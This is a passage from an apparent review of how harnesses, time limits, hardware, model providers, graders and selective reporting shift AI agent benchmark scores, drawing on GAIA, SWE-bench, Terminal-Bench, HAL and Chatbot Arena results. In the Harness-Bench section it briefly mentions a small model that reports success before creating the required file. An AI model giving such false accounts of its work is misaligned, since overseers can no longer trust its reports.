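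The paper argues against having everyone use one standard harness, because a locked harness gives a fair ranking only for that harness and hides what a better one could achieve. It cites ranking reversals as evidence that interactions between model and harness are large enough to matter, but about half of those reversals are doubtful. The last objection it addresses is that products always combine a model with a harness, so separating them is artificial. The paper accepts this for people who deploy agents but not for people who compare models, which seems right because the first group needs a system score and the second a model score. It recommends disclosing the harness behind every score on a standard form, the Harness Card, and comparing models only in a locked harness or a crossed experiment.

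In principle, a crossed experiment on long tasks with comparable models would count against the thesis if the average variance between models were larger than the average variance between harnesses. But it is hard to establish that models are comparable. Zhang, Xu and colleagues concede that they can judge this only from leaderboards, whose scores also depend on harnesses.

### A registered experiment on GAIA

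Starace (2026) published predictions before collecting data for *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*. The study ran five models in three harnesses on 139 GAIA questions, 53 from Level 1 and 86 from the harder Level 2, with three attempts at each. The first harness uses the same ReAct pattern as one of tau-bench's harnesses. In the second, a planner divides up the task, an actor uses the tools and a rater reviews progress. In the third, the model writes a full plan without tools, then carries it out from a fresh prompt that contains the plan.

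Starace predicted that, for at least one model at Level 1, the best and worst harnesses would differ by at least ten points. The gap for Claude Haiku 4.5 was well above ten points. The table gives the gaps in points. Its first two columns leave out runs that crashed because of a software defect, described below.

| Model | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 2, with those crashes counted as failures |
|---|---|---|---|
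| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 25 | 26 | 20 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13 | 22 | 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 3 | 28 | 14 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 6 | 17 | 17 |
| GPT-5.5 | 4 | 6 | 6 |

Even if the harness had no effect, noise would create a gap between the best and worst of three scores, so a gap of four or six points may be chance. The larger gaps are harder to explain that way, and a statistical test strongly rejected the hypothesis that the harnesses affected all the models equally.

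Starace's prediction that stronger models would depend less on the harness also failed. Within the Claude family, it held at Level 1, where the gap fell from 25 points for Haiku to 3 for Opus. But at Level 2, Opus had the largest gap of all, scoring 56% in ReAct and 84% in the harness with a rater.

The 28-point gap excludes runs that crashed when Anthropic's interface returned an error code that its own software library could not read. The crashes mostly affected Opus and Sonnet in the two planning harnesses at Level 2, and about 18% of Opus's runs with the rater never finished. The gap would be 14 points if those unfinished runs were all counted as failures and about 32 if they were all counted as passes. Excluding them assumes they were no harder than the rest, but runs that needed to fetch web pages may well have been harder.

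The tools also differed between harnesses: ReAct had a web browser, while the two planning harnesses had a search tool and a text editor. Any comparison with ReAct therefore mixes the effect of the tools with the effect of the planning, including the 28-point difference for Opus. The two planning harnesses had identical tools, so the difference between them is easier to interpret. At Level 2, Gemini scored 86.0% with the full plan and 75.2% with the rater. At Level 1, Haiku scored 22.6% with the full plan, clearly below its result in either of the other harnesses. Starace also ran every model with its reasoning mode off to save money, contrary to the registered plan. A separate planning step may help a model more when it can't reason at length first.

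### Comparing a harness swap with a rerun

Most harness experiments run each pairing of model and harness only once or twice, so a gap between harnesses could be the ordinary difference between two runs. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, measured that difference. They ran seven models in three harnesses that developers use: Claude Code, the open-source OpenCode, and mini-SWE-agent, whose only tool is a command line. They then repeated the runs without changing anything, covering all three harnesses for five of the models and at least one harness for the other two.

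On the 45 hardest tasks in SWE-bench Verified, swapping the harness changed the outcome of a median of 13% of tasks, and so did rerunning the same harness. Averaged over the seven models, no harness was detectably better than another. Four of the models also ran on 445 other tasks, which was enough to put limits on small differences between harnesses. In eight of the twelve comparisons of two harnesses on the same model, the difference was within five points. Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by 0.2 points on average.

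The exceptions depended on which model was paired with which harness. Qwen3.8-27B scored eight to nine points lower in OpenCode than in the other two harnesses on the larger set. The lower scores coincided with answers that hit the output limit, which OpenCode does not continue. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash did better in OpenCode than in mini-SWE-agent on the 45 hardest tasks, passing 27 on both runs against 21 and 20. Testing only one of these models would have given the wrong idea of how OpenCode affects the other.

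Liu and Han also calculated how large a difference must be for such experiments to detect it. An experiment with 45 tasks would detect a difference of a dozen points only about half the time, while one with 445 tasks would detect a difference of about five points 80% of the time. By that standard, the 100 tasks in the three-by-three grid were enough to detect the ten-point difference between H1 and H3, but far too few to rank models two or three points apart.

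Their results also suggest that the grid's harnesses were poor. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a model small enough for Liu and Han to host themselves, passed about two thirds of its SWE-bench Verified tasks in mini-SWE-agent, while GPT-5.4 averaged no more than 63.5% in any of the grid's harnesses. The samples of tasks differ, but GPT-5.4 should not score lower. The grid's limits of 50 steps and 4,096 output tokens per call probably held its models back, and when limits are that tight, a harness that wastes fewer steps and tokens gains a lot.

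Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, had earlier found small differences in pass rate between three other pairings of harness and task. They ran two models in three open-source harnesses on 50 command-line tasks, with 15 minutes per task.

| Harness | Qwen 3.6 Plus | MiniMax M2.5 | Tokens per solved task (Qwen) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goose | 48% | 38% | 28,142 |
| OpenHands-SDK | 50% | 46% | 841,201 |
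| OpenCode | 50% | 46% | 1,147,740 |

For the same model, pass rates differ by zero to eight points between harnesses, but the estimates are too imprecise to show that the harnesses are equally good. OpenCode leads Goose by eight points on MiniMax, with a 95% interval of zero to 18 points. Its two-point lead on Qwen is compatible with anything from a 12-point lead to an eight-point deficit.

The token counts differ by a factor of 40, which is too much for sampling error to explain, but differences in how the harnesses count tokens might explain part of it. Goose's figure is about 750 tokens per turn, which is very low for an agent that normally sends its instructions and the conversation so far with every call. Vats and Golev acknowledge that the harnesses count tokens differently, and Goose reports only a total, so nobody can check which tokens it includes. Liu and Han calculated the cost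 of each run from its own token counts and found a much smaller range in cost. The most expensive harness cost under 10% more than the cheapest for some models, and three to four times as much for another.

Vats and Golev's record of failures may be more useful to a buyer. Goose usually stopped when it was stuck. OpenHands-SDK more often submitted wrong solutions or used up its 40 turns, and OpenCode more often ran out of time. These patterns were similar for both models. However, OpenCode had no turn limit, so it could not have failed by running out of turns.

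### Time limits and machine resources

A slow harness loses points whenever it reaches the time limit. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) measured how many points on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a version with repaired tasks. It compared OpenAI's harness Codex with Terminus-2, the plain harness that Terminal-Bench supplies as a baseline.

At the standard time limits, GPT-5.4 scored about 20 points lower in Terminus-2 than in Codex, and GPT-5.4 mini scored about 30 points lower (29.9 in a shorter workshop version by Buchanan, Linderman and Re). When the researchers allowed both harnesses up to 32 times as long, the gap nearly disappeared for GPT-5.4 and shrank to five points for GPT-5.4 mini.

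So most of the difference was due to speed. Given enough time, GPT-5.4 could solve about as many tasks in the plain harness as in OpenAI's own, so a reader who saw only the Terminus-2 score would badly underestimate what the model can do. The 20-point difference still matters to a customer who needs the job done within the original time limit. The result covers only OpenAI models and one pair of harnesses.

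More than half of all failed runs on this benchmark had timed out. The share ranged from 18% of failures in Google's harness to 68% in Claude Code, but the harnesses ran different models, so these percentages can't be used to rank the harnesses. Terminal-Bench 4.0 has since changed the limit to eight hours for every task. Leading models rarely reach it, so harness comparisons on that version should depend much less on speed.

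Memory and processing power can change a score even when the model and the harness stay the same. In *Quantifying Infrastructure Noise in Agentic Coding Evals* (2026), Anthropic ran Terminal-Bench 2.0 with six levels of machine resources. The score was six points higher with no cap than at the strictest level, where the system killed any task that went over its recommended allowance, even for a moment.

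Up to three times the recommended allowance, the extra resources mainly prevented crashes, which fell from 5.8% of runs to 2.1%. The score barely changed, because most of the runs that crashed would have failed anyway. Beyond three times the allowance, the score rose by almost four points while crashes fell by only 1.6 percentage points, so the agents were solving tasks that they could not solve before. In one task, which requires a Bayesian network, some models begin by installing a large set of data-science packages, which crashes without plenty of memory. Others write the mathematics from scratch and need very little. The memory limit therefore favours some models because of how they approach a task, as a harness can.

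The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where five times the memory added 1.54 points. Anthropic advises being sceptical of any lead under three points unless the setups are known to match. It tested only its own models, so the right threshold for other models could be higher or lower.

### How close the models are, and how different the harnesses

*Harness-Bench* (Yao, Tan and colleagues, 2026) includes enough results to show how the split between model and harness depends on what is included in the comparison. It tested ten models in seven harnesses on 274 general work tasks, such as cleaning sales data or processing job applications. Each task has several parts, and the score gives credit for each part completed.

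Eight of the ten models are close together, with averages between 65.8 and 70.7. Gemma-4-31B averages 57.2 and Qwen3.8-27B 52.8. Among the harnesses, Nanobot is clearly the weakest for most models. Applying the same arithmetic as before to different parts of the published table gives these variances, in squared points:

| Part of the table | Model | Harness | Interaction and noise |
|---|---|---|---|
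| Eight close models, without Nanobot | 2.1 | 0.2 | 2.5 |
| Eight close models, all seven harnesses | 1.9 | 1.7 | 2.6 |
| The same plus Gemma | 12.1 | 1.9 | 2.9 |
| All ten models | 27.3 | 5.9 | 19.9 |

Adding one weak harness multiplies the harness variance by eight, and adding one weak model multiplies the model variance by six. The large interaction in the last row comes mostly from Qwen, which scored 65.1 in OpenCode but 25.9 in Goose. The percentage of a benchmark score attributed to the harness therefore depends on which models and harnesses are tested.

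The second row is a fair test of the binding constraint thesis, with comparable models, realistic tasks and up to 150 turns. When the interaction is added back into both averages, as Zhang, Xu and colleagues prefer, the variance is 4.5 between models and 4.3 between harnesses. By their stated criterion, this counts against the thesis. But the wording is loose enough that the same result also confirms it, because the thesis is only that the harness variance is often "comparable to or larger" than the model variance, and 4.3 is comparable to 4.5.

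In the current version of Harness-Bench, the harnesses' average scores span 6.6 points. Liu and Han report a span of 23.8 points for an earlier version, which had six harnesses and eight models and is one source of the belief that harnesses matter enormously.

Yao, Tan and colleagues also tested whether matching harnesses to models improves results. They picked the best harness for each model on some of the tasks and tested those choices on the others. Compared with using one shared harness, this changed the average score by at most 0.14 points in either direction. Given this small change and only one run per pairing, much of the apparent interaction between model and harness in average scores is probably noise. Matching did raise the share of tasks completed in full by about 2.5 points.

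Unlike Starace, Harness-Bench found that stronger models varied less between harnesses (a rank correlation of −0.76 between average score and spread). The two findings can both be right, because Starace tested three Claude models on one level of GAIA, while Harness-Bench covers a much wider range of ability. In *Mingbird*, Wang and Huang (2026) extend the pattern to very small models. A version of Gemma with about two billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) scored 0.821 out of 1 in their harness and 0.271 in the best of three others. Most of the failures in the other harnesses were tasks that the agent abandoned or never started. Wang and Huang wrote both the winning harness and the tasks, so the gap probably overstates their harness's advantage, but a small model that reports success before creating a file clearly benefits from a program that checks for the file.

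The medical study found something similar with larger models. Wang, Zhao and Ding ran five open models of 26 to 120 billion parameters in five harnesses, three times each, on 107 tasks. The harness and its interaction with the model together accounted for about a quarter of the variance. The harnesses usually differed more in how often the agent gave any answer than in how good its answers were.

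Zhang, Xu and colleagues stress task length more than any other explanation, but it has the least direct support. Longer tasks give a harness more chances to lose information or recover from an error. In Starace's data, excluding crashed runs, every model had a larger gap at Level 2 than at Level 1. But Liu and Han found no average difference between harnesses even on tasks that take a skilled programmer more than an hour. None of these experiments varied length alone, and harder tasks also run into time and memory limits more often.

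### Whether rankings carry over

A buyer may not mind if every score shifts by ten points, as long as the same model still ranks first. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026), which covers 33 harnesses on eight benchmarks, found that changing the harness changed agents' scores but kept their order roughly the same. It suggests that only a minority of harnesses are tuned to particular models, so their effects average out in a large collection.

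*When Agents Fail* (2026) found that changing the harness could reverse the order of models within a benchmark. *Finding the Right Fit* (2026) compared 66 pairings and found that the ranking of models and the best harness for each model both depended on the type of task. However, it ran each task once and did not match the budgets.

These results conflict less than they seem to. A ranking of many agents is stable if most of their scores are far apart, even though agents with close scores can still change places. In Harness-Bench, GPT-5.6 Sol came first in six of the seven harnesses, and Gemma came below all eight of the close models in all seven. Kimi-K3 was last of those eight in Claude Code but joint third in OpenCode.

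Agreement between harnesses on the ranking of models also depends on the benchmark. Hardy and colleagues estimate it at 0.85 out of 1 on CORE-Bench Hard but only 0.15 on OnlineMind2Web, a test of web browsing. The second estimate is very uncertain, with an interval from almost zero to 0.58.

For decision systems, the most relevant experiment is in *The Harness Is the Model* (2026), which tested whether agents follow a bank's rules of conduct. It ran four models in five harnesses on 156 cases. Averaged over the models, the share of cases handled correctly ranged only from 87.3% to 92.1% across harnesses. But qwen3.8-flash-next was the most compliant of the four models when a reviewer checked its work, at 93.6%, and the least compliant when it had to search for the policy, at 82.1%. The score of deepseek-v4.1-flash hardly changed.

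The overall test for interaction narrowly missed the usual significance threshold (*p* = 0.07), and neighbouring models' intervals overlap, so the exact ranking of models in each harness is unreliable. But the drop for qwen3.8-flash-next remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons. A bank that chose this model for its score with a reviewer, then deployed it with a searchable policy library, should expect more breaches than it would predict from that score.

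## What public leaderboards and vendor reports show

Most of the large harness effects that people quote come from leaderboards and vendors' announcements, which contain far more comparisons than the experiments do. These comparisons were not designed to isolate the harness. Two entries for the same model may also differ in budget, reasoning setting, date and grader, and whoever published an entry may have had a reason to publish that particular result. The entries are therefore good evidence that a model's score can vary a lot, but much weaker evidence of why.

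### Two harnesses on HAL

The *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* is the most careful of these records. A Princeton team built one test runner for its nine benchmarks, which cover coding, web browsing, science and customer service. (The paper calls this program the "HAL harness", but it is not part of the agent.) The test runner accepts any agent with a Python function that takes a task and returns an answer. It can start hundreds of virtual machines, records every model call and its cost, and scores the answers. The paper reports 21,730 runs with nine models, which cost about $40,000.

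The team also searched for earlier results and found only two of the nine benchmarks on which anyone had run four or more of the listed models in the same harness. Most published comparisons between these models therefore did not separate the model's effect on the score from the harness's.

HAL mostly used harnesses built for specific benchmarks. On some benchmarks it also ran a "generalist" harness, which kept the same tools and prompts across benchmarks. The table gives some of the results on SWE-bench Verified Mini, a 50-task subset of the full benchmark. The specialised harness for these tasks was SWE-Agent.

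| Model | SWE-Agent | Generalist | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini (low reasoning) | 54% | 6% | 48 |
| o3 | 46% | 0% | 46 |
| GPT-4.1 | 44% | 2% | 42 |
| GPT-5 | 46% | 12% | 34 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (high reasoning) | 54% | 24% | 30 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 54% | 42% | 12 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0% | 6% | −6 |

People cite gaps of 34 to 48 points from HAL between a model's scores in SWE-Agent and in the generalist harness, but those gaps are all for OpenAI's models. For Claude models, the gaps were 8 to 30 points. The two companies' models score about the same in SWE-Agent, while OpenAI's look almost unable to fix software in the generalist harness.

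HAL ran most configurations only once, but the 34-point gap is 17 of 50 tasks, too many to attribute to luck. The cause is less clear. SWE-Agent's code-editing tools probably help, but a software fault could also produce gaps like these. According to the paper, OpenAI broke several harnesses by dropping an option from its interface when it released o3 and o4-mini, and an agent that hits a provider's usage limit can fail silently and score zero. The o3 run that solved nothing still cost $586, more than the $483 that o3 cost in SWE-Agent, so the model was clearly doing something. The leaderboard doesn't show what it was doing, though the traces might.

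The paper concludes that specialised harnesses consistently beat the generalist one, but its appendix contains an exception. On GAIA, the generalist harness scored higher in six of the nine configurations tested in both harnesses. Claude 3.7 Sonnet at high reasoning, for example, scored 64.2% in the generalist harness and 35.8% in the specialised research harness. The main text omits these results because the team had not run every model in both.

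### CORE-Bench Hard

HAL's best-known case involves both the harness and the grader. CORE-Bench Hard covers 45 papers, and the agent has to install each paper's software, run it and answer questions about the results. In November 2025, HAL reported that Claude Opus 4.5 had scored 42% with CORE-Agent, the harness made for this benchmark. A few days later, Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, told the HAL team that the model did far better with Claude Code.

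The team checked this over three days. Kapoor's *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* (2025) reports that Opus 4.5 scored 78% in Claude Code with the original grader. According to HAL's *CORE-Bench Hard* board, it also cost less, at $87 for all the tasks against $169 in CORE-Agent. Other Claude models changed by different amounts:

| Model | CORE-Agent | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
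| Claude Opus 4.5 | 42% | 78% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44% | 62% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 33% | 47% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 51% | 42% |

Opus 4.1 scored highest of the four models in CORE-Agent and lowest in Claude Code, although its own nine-point drop was a difference of only four tasks in a single run. The HAL team had built its leaderboard on the assumption that one harness could serve all models reasonably well, and this result made the team doubt that assumption.

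Kapoor offers two explanations. Anthropic may have tuned its newer models to work in Claude Code, or CORE-Agent's detailed instructions may have helped weaker models and held back stronger ones. The two harnesses differ in so many ways that we can't tell from the scores which explanation is right. If the first is right, companies that make both models and harnesses would have an advantage, because outside developers can't train the model to suit their own product.

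Carlini had also found faults in the grader. To allow for small variations, it accepted answers within a 95% prediction interval calculated from three runs of each paper's code. When all three runs gave exactly the same number, the interval had no width, so the grader rejected answers that differed only in rounding. Other questions allowed more than one valid reading. These faults affected eight tasks, and a ninth was impossible because a dataset had gone offline.

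The team removed the impossible task and graded the other eight by hand. This raised the score of Opus 4.5 in Claude Code from 35 out of 45 (78%) to 42 out of 44 (95%). The harness change had added 36 points, and the regrading added about 17 more. The faults went unnoticed while the best agents scored around 20%, because few agents got far enough to give a correct answer that the grader would reject.

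However, only the top entry on the board, Claude Code's 95%, has a corrected score, so a buyer should not compare it directly with any other score there. Opus 4.5 in CORE-Agent still has 19 passes out of 45 from the old grader, and some of its failures may also be grading errors. If all eight faulty tasks had counted against it unfairly, its corrected score would be 27 out of 44, or 61%. Claude Code would still lead by 34 points, so the grading faults can't account for the whole harness gap.

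### Counting pairs from leaderboards

Several people have tried to make a general estimate from such cases. In *The Harness Moves the Score*, Donahue (2026) collected 64 pairs of leaderboard entries with the same model and benchmark but different harnesses. The median score gap was 15.6 points and the largest was 48.

Most of the pairs come from HAL, so the tally mainly repeats HAL's results. For the SWE-bench boards, Donahue took the lowest- and highest-scoring system for each model, which produces a larger gap than two typical harnesses would. Opus 4.1 did worse in Claude Code than in CORE-Agent, but the article leaves it out when it states that Claude Code won for every Claude generation tested and that newer models gained more. HAL's costs are totals for a whole benchmark, but the article gives them as dollars per task.

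Gundlach, Brown and colleagues analysed cost as well as accuracy in HAL's data. They converted each accuracy *p* to its logit, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), so that a gain from 94% to 95% counts for more than one from 50% to 51%. They then used regression to predict the logit from the benchmark and the logarithm of the cost. The regression explained about half of the variation (adjusted R² = 0.519). Adding the harness as a predictor improved the prediction more than adding the language model did.

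They also found that the cheapest way to reach a given accuracy sometimes cost about 100 times less in one harness than in another. They estimate that the price of a fixed level of performance falls about tenfold each year, so choosing a good harness could occasionally reduce costs as much as two years of progress would.

HAL's results on SciCode, a set of scientific programming problems, show how much the harness can change the price of running the same model. OpenAI's o4-mini at low reasoning solved six of 65 problems for $1.74 in a harness that only asked it for the code. It solved three for $46.30 in a harness that let it run code and search Wikipedia. The scores differ by only three problems, but the simpler harness was much cheaper.

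The claim that harnesses explain more of the variance in scores than models do is less secure. Most of HAL's harnesses ran on only one benchmark, so the regression can't show whether a harness that does well there would do well elsewhere. Nearly every comparison also includes the generalist harness, and one weak harness can greatly increase the variance credited to harnesses, as Nanobot did in Harness-Bench. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that their results depend on the generalist harness as a baseline. They call the work a first pass and had Claude Opus do the data analysis.

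A smaller test supports the point about price and doesn't have those problems. According to Morph, a company that sells a search component for coding harnesses, the research institute imec ran the open model GLM-5.3-Flash in two harnesses on the same 64 SWE-bench Pro tasks. The model solved 33 tasks in Codex for $22.80 of computing time, and 32 in Claude Code for $45.

### Vendor harnesses and common harnesses

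Another common kind of evidence compares a vendor's score with one from an independent leaderboard. An often cited example is Claude Opus 4.5 on SWE-bench Pro, which scored 45.9% in a common harness and 55.4% in Claude Code. Taken at face value, these scores suggest that Claude Code adds 9.5 percentage points.

The lower figure comes from Scale AI, which created the benchmark and ran the model in SWE-Agent. Morph, whose page is one of the main ways these figures spread, gives it a 95% interval of ±3.6 points. The higher figure is marked as self-reported in a chart by the company Quesma (2026), which had checked one of the chart's other scores.

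Others have run the same model on the same benchmark. Augment Code's *Auggie tops SWE-bench Pro* compares three commercial harnesses, including Auggie, which Augment sells. *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, from the non-profit Center for AI Safety (CAIS), uses the plain harness Terminus-2 and also quotes Anthropic's own result.

| Harness | Who reported the run | Score of Claude Opus 4.5 |
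|---|---|---|
| SWE-Agent | Scale | 45.9% |
| Claude Code | Augment Code | 49.8% |
| Cursor | Augment Code | 50.2% |
| Terminus-2 | CAIS | 51.4% |
| Anthropic's setup | Anthropic | 51.6% |
| Auggie | Augment Code | 51.8% |
| Claude Code | Self-reported, in Quesma's chart | 55.4% |

The two results for Claude Code differ by more than five points, which is over half of the nine-point gap attributed to the harness. Terminus-2 scored within 0.2 points of Anthropic's own figure and higher than Claude Code did when Augment ran it. The table gives no good reason to think that Claude Code adds nine points to this model's score. Differences in versions, budgets or reasoning settings could produce a gap that large.

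A bigger gap has the same problem. Morph compares two scores for GPT-5.2 Codex, a version of GPT-5.2 for programming: 56.4% in OpenAI's harness and 41.0% on Scale's leaderboard. Augment Code ran the model in the Codex harness and got 46.5%, which is 5.5 points above Scale's result and 9.9 below OpenAI's. Still, a vendor's harness may matter more for some companies' models than for others. CAIS found that OpenAI's models scored 4–25% higher in Codex than in Terminus-2, while Opus 4.5 showed almost no such gap.

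Older comparisons are often harder to trace. The figures usually given for xAI's Grok 4 on SWE-bench Verified are 58.6% in an outside harness and 72 to 75% in xAI's own. The second figure is a range, so it can't be the result of one documented run, which makes the gap weak evidence about either harness. Vals AI, an independent tester that uses a common harness, now lists Grok 4.6 at 93% or higher in every difficulty band of that benchmark, so a vendor's harness could add only a few points.

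A leaderboard may not use the same harness for every entry, even when it is described as doing so. Morph's page says that Scale runs all models through identical software, which "isolates model capability from harness quality", but footnotes from Scale's board, listed further down the page, contradict this. The top three entries ran in mini-SWE-agent and the others in an earlier harness. Some older entries had a cost cap and a limit of 50 turns, while the rest had no cost cap and up to 250 turns.

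Such changes can be large. When Scale Labs, Scale's research arm, introduced the benchmark, GPT-5 scored 23.3% using SWE-Agent. Morph's copy of the current leaderboard lists 41.8% for GPT-5 at high reasoning. A reader can't tell from the two scores whether the increase comes from the reasoning setting, the turn limit or something else.

Scale Labs' *SWE Atlas*, a leaderboard for questions about large codebases, names the harness in each row and lists some models under two harnesses. GPT-5.4 scores 40.8 in Codex and 36.3 in mini-SWE-agent. Claude Opus 4.6 scores 33.3 in Claude Code and 30.0 in mini-SWE-agent. Each model does somewhat better in its own company's harness, but GPT-5.4 leads Opus 4.6 both when they run in those harnesses and when they share mini-SWE-agent.

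### The company that hosts the model

All these comparisons assume that entries with the same model name used the same model. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* (December 2025) gives reasons to doubt this. Many evaluators reach a model through a provider, a company that runs the model on its own machines and sells access. Open models often have a dozen providers, and some run the model badly.

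Epoch measured how much scores depend on the provider serving the model. It ran several open models on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 multiple-choice science questions, changing only the provider and averaging four runs for each. Scores differed between providers for every model. Some providers cut answers short or returned nothing, and one ran GPT-OSS, OpenAI's open model, at the same reasoning level regardless of the level Epoch requested. Epoch counted errors as wrong answers after three retries, which it does not do for its own leaderboard, so the results reflect the scores an evaluator would get without noticing such errors.

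A provider can also change the model. The HAL team found that Together AI had replaced DeepSeek's R1 with a newer version on the day the newer version was released, and kept the old name. Anyone who ran one harness before that day and another after it would have credited the new model's performance to the second harness.

The way the harness calls the model also affects the score. According to Epoch AI, the Chinese developer MiniMax reported a 23-point difference on tau-bench between its own interface and the standard one that most harnesses use. That is larger than most of the harness effects in controlled experiments.

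Epoch considers the harness the most important choice in setting up an agent benchmark. The largest score differences it found from switching harness on SWE-bench Verified were 11% for GPT-5 and 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking. Epoch recommends using a standard harness to compare models and a leading commercial one to find out how much AI can do. Its SWE-bench Verified page notes a significant upgrade to its own harness in February 2026, so its scores from before and after the upgrade aren't directly comparable.

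### Picking the best of many results

Vendors usually try many prompts, settings and harness versions before they publish a score. If they publish the best result, it will tend to be too high even if they ran every test honestly, because choosing the highest score favors lucky runs.

Suppose a vendor tests *n* variants that are all equally good, with a true pass rate of μ. If each measured score has an independent, normally distributed error with standard error σ, the expected best score is

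$$\mathbb{E}[\text{best}] = \mu + \sigma\, m_n$$

where *m*ₙ is the expected largest value among *n* draws from a standard normal distribution. For ten variants *m*ₙ is about 1.54, so with a standard error of 2 points the published score will be about 3.1 points too high on average.

| Equal variants tested | Expected excess, standard error of 2 points |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.1 |
| 5 | 2.3 |
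| 10 | 3.1 |
| 20 | 3.7 |
| 50 | 4.5 |

The first five variants inflate the best score more than the next 45 do. A lead of two or three points over a rival that tested one variant could come entirely from picking the highest-scoring variant.

A standard error of 2 points is about right for a pass rate of 70% on 500 tasks. But when variants are tested on the same tasks, their errors are correlated, because an easy set of tasks raises all their scores. If the correlation is ρ, the excess is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). With a correlation of one half, ten variants would give an excess of 2.2 points instead of 3.1. Variation between reruns is not shared across variants. If it is 1.5 points, as Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus found on SWE-bench Verified, ten variants would give an excess of 2.3 points.

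Some variants are better than others, so part of the winner's lead is real. A vendor can remove most of the rest by running the chosen variant again and publishing only the second score. Averaging over repeated attempts also helps. The 15 attempts per problem that Meta used for Muse Spark would cut a 2-point error to about 0.5 points if all of the error came from variation between runs.

To measure a model's maximum ability, Gundlach and colleagues advise leaderboards to run it in several harnesses and report the best score. This is sensible, but the score will be too high unless someone repeats the winning run, because the highest of several scores is likely to have benefited from chance. Even if ten harnesses were equally good, the best and worst scores would still be expected to differ by about six points if each had a standard error of 2 points. This is one reason to distrust Donahue's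 lowest-to-highest comparisons.

### *The Leaderboard Illusion*

The best-known dispute about selective reporting concerned Chatbot Arena, where people see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the one they prefer. In *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), Singh, Nan and colleagues reported that a few large companies could test many private versions of a model there and publish only the best. They counted 27 private versions that Meta tested before releasing Llama 4. They also submitted two copies of the same model and got different scores, which showed that a company could gain just by entering a model more than once. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which had its own models on the leaderboard.

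LMArena, the organisation that ran the leaderboard, replied that the study contained errors and that any developer could submit versions for testing before release. It argued that if one company chose to test more versions than another, this was not unfair to the other company. It also said it made no sense to publish scores for models that the public couldn't use. Equal access would make the contest fairer between companies, but it would not remove the upward bias in the winning score. New votes on the released model can remove that bias if the leaderboard stops counting the votes that led the company to choose that version.

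LMArena had already changed its rules that April, after Meta entered a version of Llama 4 customised for conversation rather than the one it released. The released version ranked far lower when LMArena tested it. After the study, LMArena also said it would revise how it chose models to show voters. The study describes the Arena of early 2025, so its counts are weak evidence about the leaderboard today. Most agent benchmarks, however, have no new votes coming in to correct a score that was high by luck, and vendors still decide which run to publish.

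### Services that combine several models

Some leaderboard entries use several models. A routing service, for instance, sends each request to whichever model it expects to handle it well or cheaply. The argument for ranking such services beside single models is that customers can buy either, and care about the result and the price. The argument against is that readers take a leaderboard of models as a ranking of models, and that a service can change the models behind its name without telling anyone, so nobody can reproduce its score later.

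Quesma's chart for SWE-bench Pro mixes agents and models, and labels each row as one or the other. Blitzy, an agent, is first with 66.5%, and the highest row labelled as a model is GPT-5.4 with 57.7%. The labels keep readers from mistaking Blitzy for a better model than GPT-5.4, but GPT-5.4 also needed a harness to get its score, and its row doesn't list one.

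## Harnesses tuned to a benchmark

A vendor that tests many variants and publishes the best one gains a few points from luck. Developers can gain far more by studying where their system fails on a benchmark, changing the harness to prevent those failures and running the benchmark again. Researchers call this harness optimisation, or harness evolution when a model makes the changes.

Tuning a harness can raise a benchmark score in three ways. The harness may use a better general method, such as testing code before submitting it. It may use more computation on each task, such as by making several attempts. Or it may fit the particular tasks in the benchmark, with hints that would be useless elsewhere. The difference between the scores before and after tuning usually combines all three effects.

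### Tuning by hand

LangChain, a company that makes software for building agents, raised its coding agent's score from 52.8% to 66.5% on the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.0 without changing the model, GPT-5.2-Codex. *Improving Deep Agents with harness engineering* (Trivedy, 2026) describes how, after each round, a set of agents read the traces, worked out what had gone wrong and suggested changes. Most often, the coding agent had failed because it wrote a solution, reread the code, decided it looked fine and stopped. LangChain therefore told it to write and run tests, and added a step that reminds it to check its work against the task when it tries to finish.

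Those changes would probably help with most programming, but others suit the benchmark in particular. The harness warns the agent when time is running out, although Trivedy notes that real coding work rarely has strict time limits. The agent scored 53.9% at the model's highest reasoning setting, where it often ran out of time, and 63.6% at the next setting down. Nearly ten points could depend on matching the reasoning setting to the benchmark's time limits. The final version used the highest setting only for planning and checking.

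Trivedy warns that a change fitted to one task can hurt performance on others, but reports scores only on tasks that LangChain had already studied, so we can't tell how much of the 13.7-point gain would carry over to a customer's work.

### Letting a model rewrite the harness

In *Agentic Harness Engineering*, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026) automated the whole tuning process. They started from a harness with a single command-line tool and ran GPT-5.4 on all 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2, at least twice per task. One agent then wrote a report on why each task had passed or failed. Another edited the harness's files and predicted which tasks each edit would fix or break. The system tested those predictions in the next round and undid edits that had not worked.

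After ten rounds, which took about 32 hours, the pass rate rose from 69.7% to 77.0%. OpenAI's Codex harness scored 71.9%. The gain is between six and seven of the 89 tasks. Lin and colleagues picked the best round by its score on those same tasks, so some of the gain is probably luck.

The editing agent was much better at predicting improvements than damage. About 34% of the tasks it expected to fix started passing, five times the rate for random guesses. Of the tasks it flagged as at risk, 12% got worse, about twice the random rate.

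Lin and colleagues argue that the harness contains general engineering experience, because it also helped other models. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, for example, gained 10.1 points with it. These gains show that the harness is not fitted to GPT-5.4 alone, but it may still be fitted to the tasks, since the other models ran on the same 89. GPT-5.4's own gain shrank from 7.3 points to 2.3 when the model ran at a higher or lower reasoning setting than the one used for tuning.

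SWE-bench Verified was the better test because it played no part in the tuning. The tuned harness used 12% fewer tokens there. Its score rose from 75.2% to 75.6%, a difference of two tasks out of 500, which is too small to show that the tuning improved accuracy on new tasks.

### Gains on held-out tasks

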